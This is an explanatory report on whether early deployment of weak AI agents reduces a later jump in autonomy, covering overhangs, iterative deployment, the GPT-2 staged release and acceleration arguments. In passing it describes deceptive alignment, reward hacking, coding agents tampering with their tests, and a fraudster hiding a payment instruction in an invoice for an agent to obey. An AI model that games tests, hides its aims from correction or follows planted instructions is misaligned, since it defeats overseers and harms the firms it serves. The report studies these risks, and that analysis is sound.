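# Whether deploying weak AI agents early prevents a later jump in autonomy

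## What a weak agent and an autonomy overhang are

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software services or sending messages. Over the past few years, developers have moved from chatbots, which answer questions, towards agents, which carry out tasks. People who work on AI safety disagree about when agents should reach the public. Some want developers to release them while they are still too weak to do catastrophic harm. They argue that firms, governments and ordinary users would then get used to autonomous software gradually, and that developers would not build up a large store of unused ability that could come into use all at once. Others reply that early release brings in money, data and dependence, and so makes powerful autonomous systems arrive sooner. A third group would accept release to a few users,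 under conditions. People who agree on the facts can still misunderstand each other, because "agent", "weak", "overhang" and "deployment" each have several meanings.

### Agents and autonomy

The field has no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its systems, applies a simpler test and counts a system as an agent if it has tools it can use to take actions. This test suits a dispute about risk because a system with tools can mistakenly send an email or delete a file, not just give a bad answer.

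The core of such a system is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Programmers surround the model with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, carries out whatever tool call the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. This loop runs until the model indicates that it has finished or a person stops the loop. Improving the scaffold can improve the agent without changing the model.

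Autonomy is how much an agent does, and for how long, without a person approving or correcting it. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls it a design decision and grades it by the role left to the user, from an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help to an observer who mostly watches. One of its examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent has very little power but high autonomy, because it can run all day unsupervised. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction becomes rarer or weaker.

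Companies already deliberately give agents less autonomy than they are capable of. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two such agents at their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and execute a whole repair from a single request, but a person approves the consequential steps because an unsupervised repair can corrupt downstream systems. The other reads field reports and can size equipment for wells, but the company only lets it give advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is in the well. Both agents are permitted to operate one level below their ability on the company's five-level scale, and the company can change the permission without reassessing the ability. The paper is evidence that a firm can keep ability and permission separate, but it gives no error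 rates, so how much safety this adds is still an open question.

### Weak and trusted

"Weak" refers to an agent's ability, which is usually measured by its time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced this measure in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks and times them, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

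This number measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do. The number also comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. Even within this set of tasks, ability is uneven. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a short horizon may therefore still be good at a particular dangerous task.

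People call an agent weak relative to the frontier, which has moved so quickly that an agent that looks weak in late 2026 might have been the best in the world in early 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of the frontier, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The revised version of the same paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. METR (2026) then enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

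The case for early release therefore needs an absolute definition of "weak" rather than a relative one. A weak agent must be unable to do catastrophic harm, even if it behaves badly or someone misuses it. Neither a time horizon nor a test of the model alone can show that an agent is weak in this sense. *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 online essay, points out that a model may pose little risk by itself but show dangerous abilities once someone connects it to a powerful scaffold. A judgement of weakness has to cover the model together with its scaffold, tools and permissions.

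A trusted weak agent is one whose developer judges it safe to deploy because its abilities are limited and tests have shown how it behaves within them. "Trusted" refers to the evidence about behaviour, so an agent can be weak without being trusted, or trusted without being weak. A mail assistant that can manage only ten-minute tasks is weak, but if nobody has checked what it does with a confusing request, it is not yet trusted and may delete the wrong folder. A very capable agent can be trusted with a narrow job if it has an excellent record on that job. Trust is also limited to what has been tested, and a year of reading mail without incident is little evidence of how the same assistant would handle a bank account.

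### Overhang, from hardware to autonomy

The term "overhang" was first used in this discussion for computer hardware. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, it means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software for them. Suppose the world has 100,000 suitable chips and the new software needs 1,000 of them. As soon as one copy runs, its owners can run a hundred by taking chips away from other work. If the software instead needs all 100,000, the first system is expensive and remains the only one for a while. The change is more abrupt in the first case because the chips for more copies already exist. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, from a forum where much of this debate takes place, emphasizes the trigger, a new algorithm that uses existing computing power far more efficiently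 than earlier ones.

Usage has since drifted. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that researchers use several incompatible definitions, and advises anyone who needs the term to define it each time. In this report, an overhang is existing ability that nobody is using yet but that could come into use quickly. This excludes unused ability that takes twenty years to spread, which is slow adoption.

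Writers on agents extended the idea of an overhang from chips to behaviour. *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 essay, described a gap between models' skill at short tasks and their poor performance at long plans, and warned that better scaffolds or training might close it within weeks or months. That description fits 2023 better than 2026, when agents complete tasks of many hours, but the mechanism does not depend on the date. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a 2024 post, adds that goal-directed agents will be able to use planning and forecasting tools that people built for other purposes. The two pieces recommend opposite responses, so believing in an overhang does not commit anyone to early release. The 2024 post suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planning tools before the stock of tools grows too large. The 2023 essay argues that a rush to build agents would make everyone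 less safe, and argues for stopping the training of more powerful models instead.

### Three gaps

An autonomy overhang is an overhang of autonomous action. It consists of three gaps, and different people have to act to close each one.

- **The engineering gap** consists of cheap improvements that would make existing models better agents but that nobody has made. Programmers close it. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) describes the condition for it: heavy spending on models and light spending on agents, so that small extra sums buy large gains.
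- **The use gap** is the difference between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people grant them. Users and managers close it, sometimes by changing one setting. Anthropic calls it "deployment overhang" and reports signs of it among its own users.
- **The preparedness gap** is the difference between what agents can do and what laws, institutions and defences are ready for. Legislators, banks, insurers and security teams close it, usually slowly. It contains no unused ability; it governs how much damage follows when the engineering gap and the use gap close fast.

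A firm might buy an AI assistant to handle a shared mailbox. At first the assistant only reads the mail and writes a summary for a clerk each morning. The underlying model could also write competent replies, but nobody has connected it to outgoing mail, given it a record of past correspondence or added a step that checks the recipient's address. A programmer might need a week to close this engineering gap.

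Once she has finished, the assistant can send mail, but the firm still wants the clerk to approve every message. Her work has closed the engineering gap for sending and widened the use gap. After some months of approving nearly every draft unchanged, the clerk switches approval off, which closes the use gap. The firm still has no rule on whether a price the assistant quotes is binding, and its customers do not know that a machine wrote to them. This preparedness gap has become more pressing because the assistant now sends mail without approval. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

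Letting the assistant make payments raises the stakes. Connecting it to the bank is another small programming job, and permission to pay is another setting, perhaps with a €200 limit that someone later removes. A fraudster can then target the assistant directly by hiding an instruction to pay in the text of an invoice. The usual safeguards, such as a second signature or a call to the supplier, assume that a person in the chain might grow suspicious. A firm that moves from reading to paying over two years, and starts with small sums, can discover this weakness while little money is at risk. A firm whose first assistant reads, sends and pays from the day of purchase may discover it at the same time as every other firm that bought the product. But even the slower firm learns about invoice fraud only once its assistant can pay, though it learns other things from the months of reading and sending.

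A wide use gap can also reflect good judgment. Zheng and colleagues call the distance between what their agents can do and what they may do "a deliberate governance choice". Whether such restraint amounts to an overhang depends on how firmly people hold to it. If one competitor's success would lead a whole industry to drop its approval steps within a month, an overhang exists, however prudent each firm looked beforehand. All three gaps can also reopen whenever a developer releases a stronger model.

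### Three meanings of deployment

In a public release, the developer offers the office assistant to anyone with an account. In a limited deployment, the developer offers it to few users, such as fifty pilot firms, or for few tasks, and can monitor its use and withdraw access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term "internal deployment" for a system that does real work, but only for staff within the organisation that made it.

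California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both regulate internal use separately, for instance by requiring large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. Both also call for developers to review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines that word, as Kwon and Casper note, and the omission is a small part of the preparedness gap.

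Internal use is at least as risky as public release. Employees often work with versions of a model that comply with any request, and their agents may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's agent can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal systems may also run under fewer safety constraints than released ones, but concedes that outsiders have too little information to know. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that a developer may use a system internally before releasing it, or never release it. Public release at least produces user reports, press coverage and independent research. A developer that withholds its agents from the public but uses them in-house can keep closing the engineering gap while the use and preparedness gaps widen outside the company, where people can't see what is coming.

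### The claim in dispute

The claim is that releasing weak agents early makes a later jump in autonomy smaller or slower. A jump is a rise in autonomous action that is too fast for people and institutions to adjust to as it happens. The claim doesn't cover how soon dangerous systems arrive, so early release could make the rise more gradual and still bring those systems sooner.

Whether the claim is true also depends on what "otherwise" refers to. If it means releasing the same agents later, early release is better only if the extra months of experience are worth whatever acceleration they cause. If it means using the agents only inside the developer, early release has the advantage of visibility, and in-house use may speed up AI research anyway. If it means that nobody builds agents, the answer depends on whether developers keep training stronger models, because the stock of unused capability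 has much less to grow from if they stop.

Five factual questions follow.

- Does faster progress now mean slower progress later? Early work on agents may use up easy improvements that would otherwise arrive in a rush, or it may attract money that keeps the pace high.
- Does use catch up with capability? Release narrows the use gap only if people extend permissions at least as fast as models improve.
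- Do lessons from weak agents hold for stronger ones? Faults that people find and fix in a mail assistant may not be the faults of a system that can plan for weeks.
- Do institutions adapt after exposure and incidents? Firms and legislators may respond to small failures with better rules, or get used to them.
- Can people reverse their reliance on agents? If the firm has dismissed the clerk and forgotten how to run the mailbox without the assistant, it can no longer withdraw permission at an acceptable cost.

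## The case for deploying weak agents early

People who want developers to release weak agents early rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that if nobody makes the easy improvements to agents now, many people will make them at once later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on language models at OpenAI, made this argument in his 2023 post on sharing information about language model capabilities. The second is that if AI improves in small steps, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI took this position in March 2025. The two arguments fit together well, but Christiano was not arguing for release, and his reasoning supports it only with some additions.

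### Dry tinder

Christiano worried that if companies spent heavily on models and little on agents, the engineering of agents would fall behind. He called the neglected improvements "dry tinder" because investment in agents would rise sharply as soon as they looked profitable.

Suppose that ten inexpensive changes, such as keeping a record of past correspondence or adding a way to recover from errors, would each make an office assistant noticeably better. If a few programmers work on assistants continuously, they might find one change every two months, so users would see ten modest improvements over 20 months. If nobody works on assistants until a competitor shows that they make money, a hundred teams start at once and find all ten changes in three months. The assistants end up equally good either way, but in the second case users and regulators have only three months to adjust instead of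 20.

Early work on agents therefore slows later progress. Christiano guessed that each day gained early removes about half a day of progress later. He thought this could be a good trade even though it brings capable agents sooner, because he valued time later more than time now. He expected far more people to work on safety once AI systems were visibly risky, and to have realistic failures to study in the laboratory. He also thought that governments respond mainly to what AI systems can already do. He applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. He thought the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, because further progress would have cost sums that few could raise and would have been easier to regulate.

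Christiano also favoured better agents because they reduce the need for powerful models. A very powerful model can do a difficult job, but so can a weaker one if a good scaffold breaks the job into stages. He preferred the weaker model, partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only to avoid correction while it pursues some other aim. He thought this danger grows with the complexity of the model that developers optimise as a single unit. With good scaffolds, models too simple to deceive people might give useful help with safety research or provide a demonstration that persuades governments to act.

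That comparison holds the level of ability fixed, but a company with a better scaffold and a bigger model will normally sell the two together. Christiano wrote that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. His argument for early release is most persuasive when people get more out of existing models while holding back on training stronger ones, and less persuasive without that restraint.

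### From better agents to released agents

Christiano said he was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents, but tentatively guessed it was positive. He advised strongly against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, because researchers at AI companies were already looking for the same improvements and a safety-minded person would add little. The practical question he addressed was whether ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, should publish its tasks, its results and some details of the agents it had tested, so someone could agree with his whole post and still want agents kept off the market.

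Advocates of release must first add the premise that release causes the engineering work. Christiano's post gives this some support. He expected general tricks for building agents to matter less than the laborious work of fitting them to particular fields, which people do when they roll out products. A company that sells an agent for insurance claims discovers problems that no research laboratory would look for, and it could not discover them without customers. Publishing test results alone would leave this work undone, so it could still contribute to a later jump in autonomy.

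Advocates of early deployment must also believe that releasing agents does not create unused abilities faster than people learn to use them. Revenue from agents can pay for larger models, and each larger model brings new abilities that nobody has yet learned to use. Christiano accepted that successful agents would draw investment into machine learning generally, which is one reason for his ambivalence.

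The effect of deploying an agent early also depends on what would have happened anyway. A commenter under the post gave the example of ChaosGPT, a 2023 project that set an agent the goal of destroying humanity. If someone is about to build such an agent regardless, testing a similar one carefully in a controlled setting is useful. Building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried is much harder to defend. Similarly, a developer changes little by releasing a commercial agent a month before rivals sell an equivalent, but a developer with a year's lead may bring the whole market forward by a year. As the commenter admitted, people rarely know in advance which case they are in. Several companies may each release an agent only because they expect the others to.

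Finally, the dry-tinder argument covers only the engineering gap. It doesn't show that people will grant agents suitable permissions, or that banks and legislatures will be ready for them. Christiano argued that wider understanding of what models can do reduces risk, since developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate a system. But evaluators can spread that understanding by publishing their findings, without releasing the agent. Supporters of release therefore need a reason to think that use teaches people things that testing cannot, and OpenAI's argument gives one.

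### Steps that people can read

Christiano's optimism about agents depended on how he expected developers to build them. In 2023 the best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that had a language model write a plan in ordinary English, divide it into smaller tasks and carry them out one at a time. A person who understood the goal would probably approve each step. Programmers did not have to express the goal as a number, so the agent had no score to cheat on. A supervisor could read the plan, see which part had gone wrong and step in. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

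Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that developers would not keep building agents this way. He expected them to turn to end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the final result on complicated tasks and lets it work out how to get there. Planning would then move inside the model, where nobody could read it. He regarded this as "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone who hoped to inspect or correct agents. He also doubted that elaborate scaffolds helped much, since AutoGPT did not really work. When another commenter pointed to Voyager, a scaffolded agent that played Minecraft fairly well, Habryka accepted the example but suspected that people built such scaffolds because they could not retrain the model. He guessed that OpenAI would mostly just train its models instead.

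Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He offered to bet that models' advantage when they reasoned in writing, rather than answering at once, would keep growing, and that they would do better still when they used tools. He also revised the post to make clear that he was defending better scaffolds, not better end-to-end training.

Habryka's prediction about training has held up for the agents of 2025 and 2026. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in late 2024, leading developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and completed tasks, and the gains have been much more than marginal. Many scaffolds have shrunk to a simple loop in which the model chooses its own next step. Reward hacking also appeared before agents reached human-level usefulness, and by 2025 testers were regularly catching coding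 agents that tampered with the tests they were supposed to pass. But Christiano's proposed bet has also done well. Current agents write out long chains of reasoning and owe much of their ability to tools, so a supervisor still has a good deal to read. The supervisor can no longer assume, however, that the written steps are the kind a human would have approved, or that they fully explain what the agent does.

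The dry-tinder argument still holds, because unused improvements can pile up whether or not anyone can read an agent's steps. But there is now much less assurance that releasing weak agents early is safe. Developers have to establish by testing the safety that Christiano hoped the agents' design would provide.

### Learning from the current system

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in the series. If a leap were coming, developers could learn little about it from today's products and could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the current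 one, so its faults should show up earlier in milder forms. Developers who watch real use can then correct those faults before they become more harmful. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment and concludes that under continuous progress "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Developers cannot learn everything about how people will use an agent from their own laboratory tests, because millions of users bring purposes, mistakes and malice that testers did not anticipate. For example, developers might test whether an office assistant summarises a firm's mail accurately and never discover that clerks stop opening the originals.

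The argument depends on both how smoothly ability improves and how much it changes between releases. Even if ability rises smoothly, users experience jumps when a company releases models far apart. METR's estimate of the frontier time horizon more than doubled between two versions of the same 2025 paper. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a similar point in Beatrice Nolan's 2025 Fortune article, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

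A small gain in ability can bring a large increase in danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but expects what he calls phase changes, points at which precautions that worked on one model stop working on the next. He thinks a safeguard may well fail just as a more dangerous ability arrives, since the ability can be what defeats the safeguard. For a simple example of a small gain bringing a large danger, suppose a firm removes the last human approval from its payment process. Its agent may be only slightly better than last year's, but nobody now checks for mistakes before the money is sent.

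OpenAI makes some of these concessions itself. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for systems that developers train differently. It also foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and lists other options for them, such as releasing them only to trusted users, or keeping them in-house and releasing tools they have invented. Its argument therefore favours open release only up to some level of risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that the new view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, and OpenAI offered an example from its own history.

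### The GPT-2 dispute

In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. It later cited that decision as an example of its old outlook, when it treated systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". On this reading, GPT-2 was harmless, and the people who saw danger in it were expecting a sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led policy research at the company, publicly disputed this. According to Nolan, he replied that no part of the decision was based on the idea of a sudden AGI, and that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment by releasing the model in stages and sharing what it learned at each stage. He was more worried about the future, because the new account seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist by default and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before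 a company would hold anything back. He called this mentality very dangerous for advanced systems.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the reasons. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and it listed fake news, impersonation and spam. None of these fears depends on a leap to AGI. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The release itself, as described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), also looks like iterative deployment. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and larger ones in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November. Between releases, the company watched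 online forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside research groups access to larger versions, so that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the next. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest version could still change its plan for the full model.

Some of those findings influenced the outcome. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of text from the different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the version before it 6.72 and the one before that 6.07. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, as well as having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Brundage co-authored the 2019 report and so has a stake in how people remember it, but an outside account agrees with him. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the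 first partial release as an attempt to allow time for testing, preparation against misuse and society to adapt.

OpenAI is right that the harm people feared in 2019 did not appear that year. But nobody could have known this beforehand, so it does not show that the caution was a mistake. As Mowshowitz points out, critics at the time wanted the complete model published immediately, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) links to a retrospective by Jack Clark, another of the people responsible, who compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

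The episode therefore supports staged release more than early release in general. It is also weak evidence about agents. GPT-2 produced text and took no actions, and a nine-month delay was possible partly because others cooperated. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. A company that sells agents to businesses in 2026 can expect its competitors to be much less willing to wait.

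### Exposure

Advocates' simplest argument is that early deployment makes people familiar with AI. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues hoped that releasing GPT-2 slowly would give the public time to become a little more skeptical of what they read. After ChatGPT, OpenAI claimed that discussions about adopting AI had gone better because the participants had used it. Watching an assistant misread an email gives a manager a better sense of what to delegate than reading a report on error rates.

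Early deployment can work only if people use systems that resemble the ones coming later. People who get wrong answers from a chatbot learn to check its answers, but they don't learn what happens when an agent with the same fault can send payments. Three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it called the gap between typical use and actual ability "immense". Advocates can take this as a reason to release agents as well as chatbots, but it also suggests that a widely used product can leave most people with an outdated idea of the technology.

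Early agents must also reach the right people. If programmers are the main early users, software firms will learn how to supervise agents, but hospitals won't. Closing the preparedness gap depends most on auditors, insurers, bank staff and officials gaining experience with agents, and many of them won't try one unless someone makes it part of their job.

### Learning from incidents

Early release could also lead to small accidents instead of large ones. For example, a firm might discover invoice fraud while its assistant can pay only small sums. Such an accident is useful only if someone notices it, recognises that the agent caused it, and tells the developer and other firms. The developer must then find a remedy before releasing the next model, and must still be able to change or withdraw the agent in the meantime.

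The GPT-2 release shows how incomplete the first of these steps can be. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people who discussed misusing the model but apparently lacked the skill to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and well-funded criminal groups are much harder to observe, so the forums were poor evidence about the most capable adversaries. Failures of agents inside companies are also hard to observe, since a firm that loses money through its assistant has little reason to publicise it.

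Outside researchers can find faults that a developer overlooks or would prefer not to see, but only if they have access and don't fear losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that auditors may worry about losing their place in a staged release if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. OpenAI described a more limited earlier practice, in which GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT both began as private betas, with risk analysis before release and studies of pilot projects in new areas of use.

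Research also takes time. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, writes that substantial work on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months and sometimes years. She gives an example of a developer losing that time quickly. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, which it could have changed or shut down, and planned to release the model later. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened.

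Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. He described OpenAI's policy as reckless experimentation on the public. Developers can partly answer this objection for weak agents, because the failures should be small and a developer can compensate the people affected. That answer becomes less convincing as agents improve, and it always depends on correctly judging that the agent is weak.

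### Institutional adaptation

The largest promised benefit of early deployment is that laws, firms and professions will adjust while agents are still manageable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability, given how widely it has spread. It sorts measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to where they interrupt the chain of events that leads to harm. For an assistant that pays invoices, each kind of measure could be taken without changing the agent. Avoidance could mean accepting invoices only from verified senders, which would make fraud harder to attempt. Defence could mean that the bank holds the first payment to any new account until a person confirms it, which would make an attempt less likely to succeed. A remedy, such as insurance, would limit the loss after the money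 had gone.

Bernardi and colleagues observe that some adaptation happens spontaneously but that it usually benefits from planning. In their example, pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom fell partly because people became more careful around cars, but speed limits and road safety campaigns also helped. They propose a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, assesses possible responses, carries one out and measures the result. Releasing agents early gives people something to observe in the first step, but the later steps need an organisation with the authority, staff and money to act, which a product launch does not provide.

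Societies also differ in how much disturbance they can take. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the ability to absorb and recover from a shock, the longer-term ability to plan and adjust, and the ability to rebuild institutions altogether. A bank copes with invoice fraud when it refunds the victims, and adapts when it redesigns its payment checks for customers represented by software. A run of incidents could keep its staff too busy with refunds to get to the redesign.

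Deployment can also weaken the resilience it is supposed to build. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that firms that deploy agents affect outsiders' risks, cultural habits and how institutions work, however well each firm measures its own exposure. For example, a supplier whose invoices are handled by a firm's AI assistant did not choose that assistant, and the firm will miss the supplier's losses if it tracks only its own.

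OpenAI itself does not expect release alone to be enough. In its 2025 recommendations, it compares what AI will need to the growth of cybersecurity, which involved encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams as well as better software. It wants governments to help build something similar for AI. Cybersecurity developed over decades, alongside an internet already in use, but the institutions for agents would have to form between one model and the next.

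## The case that early deployment speeds progress and entrenches dependence

Opponents of early release think it gives institutions less time to adapt. They argue that sales of weak agents fund the development of strong ones, so dangerous systems arrive sooner. They also argue that people who hand work over to agents gradually lose the ability to take it back, even if no agent misbehaves.

### How sales could pay for stronger agents

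Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives one of the clearest descriptions of the first process, from which her company profits. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she calls it a flywheel. Computing power produces better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in paying users, whose "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". She expects the next phase to be agents that run continuously and act across many tools.

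Friar's evidence is that OpenAI's revenue and computing power grew at about the same rate from 2023 to 2025. She takes this to mean that a shortage of computing power held sales back, which supports only the half of the loop in which more computing power leads to more sales. Critics of release also need to show that more sales lead to more computing power, and the best evidence for that is her remark that OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees real demand. A company that doesn't release its agent has no such demand to show its backers. But customers also take up computing power that researchers could have used, so sales speed up research only if they pay for more chips than the customers occupy.

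Use also produces information. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar writes that customers show the company where its products are useful and where they cause trouble, and that this helps shape its research. That is a weaker claim than that OpenAI trains its models on customers' records. Such records would be valuable for reinforcement learning, because an agent's log records each step it took and often whether the customer accepted the result. But many businesses don't let suppliers train on their data, so use is less certain to speed progress this way than through revenue.

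Rivals also respond to early releases. Mowshowitz describes the 2022 release of ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a massive increase in use of language models, interest in them and spending on them. The release also brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn the company into a product company. OpenAI treats the release as a test of whether people expected AI to progress smoothly or in leaps, but Mowshowitz answers that its main effects had little to do with that question. A developer can therefore be right that the next system will resemble the current one and still misjudge a release, because the release affects how soon the next system comes. Competitors may copy a released model by training their own on its outputs. If companies get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, it also becomes harder for any of them to wait.

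ChatGPT is only one case, and the race it started can't be started again. Investors in 2026 already know that AI can make money, so only an agent well ahead of the competition, such as the first that can reliably run a company's accounts, is likely to speed up the race much.

### The dispute over closing overhangs

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, called the overhang argument dangerous in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The post answers Christiano's defence of training models on people's ratings of their answers, so it concerns research rather than the sale of agents, but its main point applies to both. To close an overhang, someone has to discover what existing models can do and spread the knowledge, and Conjecture sees no clear difference between that and making AI more capable.

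Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason in writing before it answers. For a few years, few people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick. Once it became public, developers began training models to reason this way. Conjecture believes the delay slowed progress drastically, but the post offers no evidence for this, and a commenter asked for some.

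OpenAI has since provided a clearer example. Without retraining GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed how the model retained its earlier reasoning and managed its working context. The model's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed only a sixth as much output. The change both closed part of the engineering gap and made AI more capable, so the important question is how it affects later progress.

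Conjecture argued that small gains now have large effects later because progress compounds. A commenter replied that this is false if ability grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its current level (dC/dt = kC). If ability doubles every year, for example, a discovery that makes systems 10% better brings every later threshold forward by about seven weeks, whether someone makes it this year or in five years. The commenter also pointed out that the "small" increase on Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

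Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and that sum grows by 20% a year, the total is far larger after ten years. The commenter asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it was made. This is a fair objection to the example, but money can also raise the growth rate itself. If a dangerous system is ten yearly doublings away and extra revenue makes ability grow 10% faster, the system arrives after about nine years instead of ten. If it is twenty doublings away, it arrives almost two years sooner. This version of the acceleration argument fits commercial release better than a single research trick, because customers keep paying.

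Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that closing an overhang would be obviously good under two conditions. First, it must be almost certain that someone would close it eventually. Second, closing it early must leave later progress unchanged, which requires that an impressive demonstration attracts no extra investment, the extra months of use produce no new insights, and the overhang is not the last obstacle to AGI. A commercial release can hardly meet the second condition, since companies release products partly to attract investment and learn from customers. But these conditions are for a benefit with no downside, and defenders of the overhang argument in the same discussion claimed only that smaller overhangs make up for some of the time lost.

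Conjecture also wanted people to hold such arguments to a much higher standard, because anyone who finds a reason to advance AI stands to gain money and prestige, and any one group can act without the others' consent. The warning applies even more to companies that defend releasing agents they sell.

### What developers would do anyway

The best reply to the acceleration argument is that developers would use their agents internally even if they never sold them. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the text its models produce each week for the company's own work. Agents write far more text per task than chatbots do, so this figure overstates their share of the work, but employees clearly use them routinely, even in the finance department. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve the software that runs its models, which cut the cost of serving them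 by 20%. A developer can use agents this way without selling them. If agents speed up AI progress mainly by helping developers build AI, a ban on selling them would hide that work from the public without stopping it.

Critics can answer that an in-house agent saves time and salaries but earns no revenue. Investors might finance a laboratory for a while based on private demonstrations, but they would eventually want sales. Keeping agents off the market would therefore slow the commercial loop but leave the research loop running. As agents get better at AI research, withholding them from customers delays progress less, and outsiders have a greater need to know how the developer uses them in-house.

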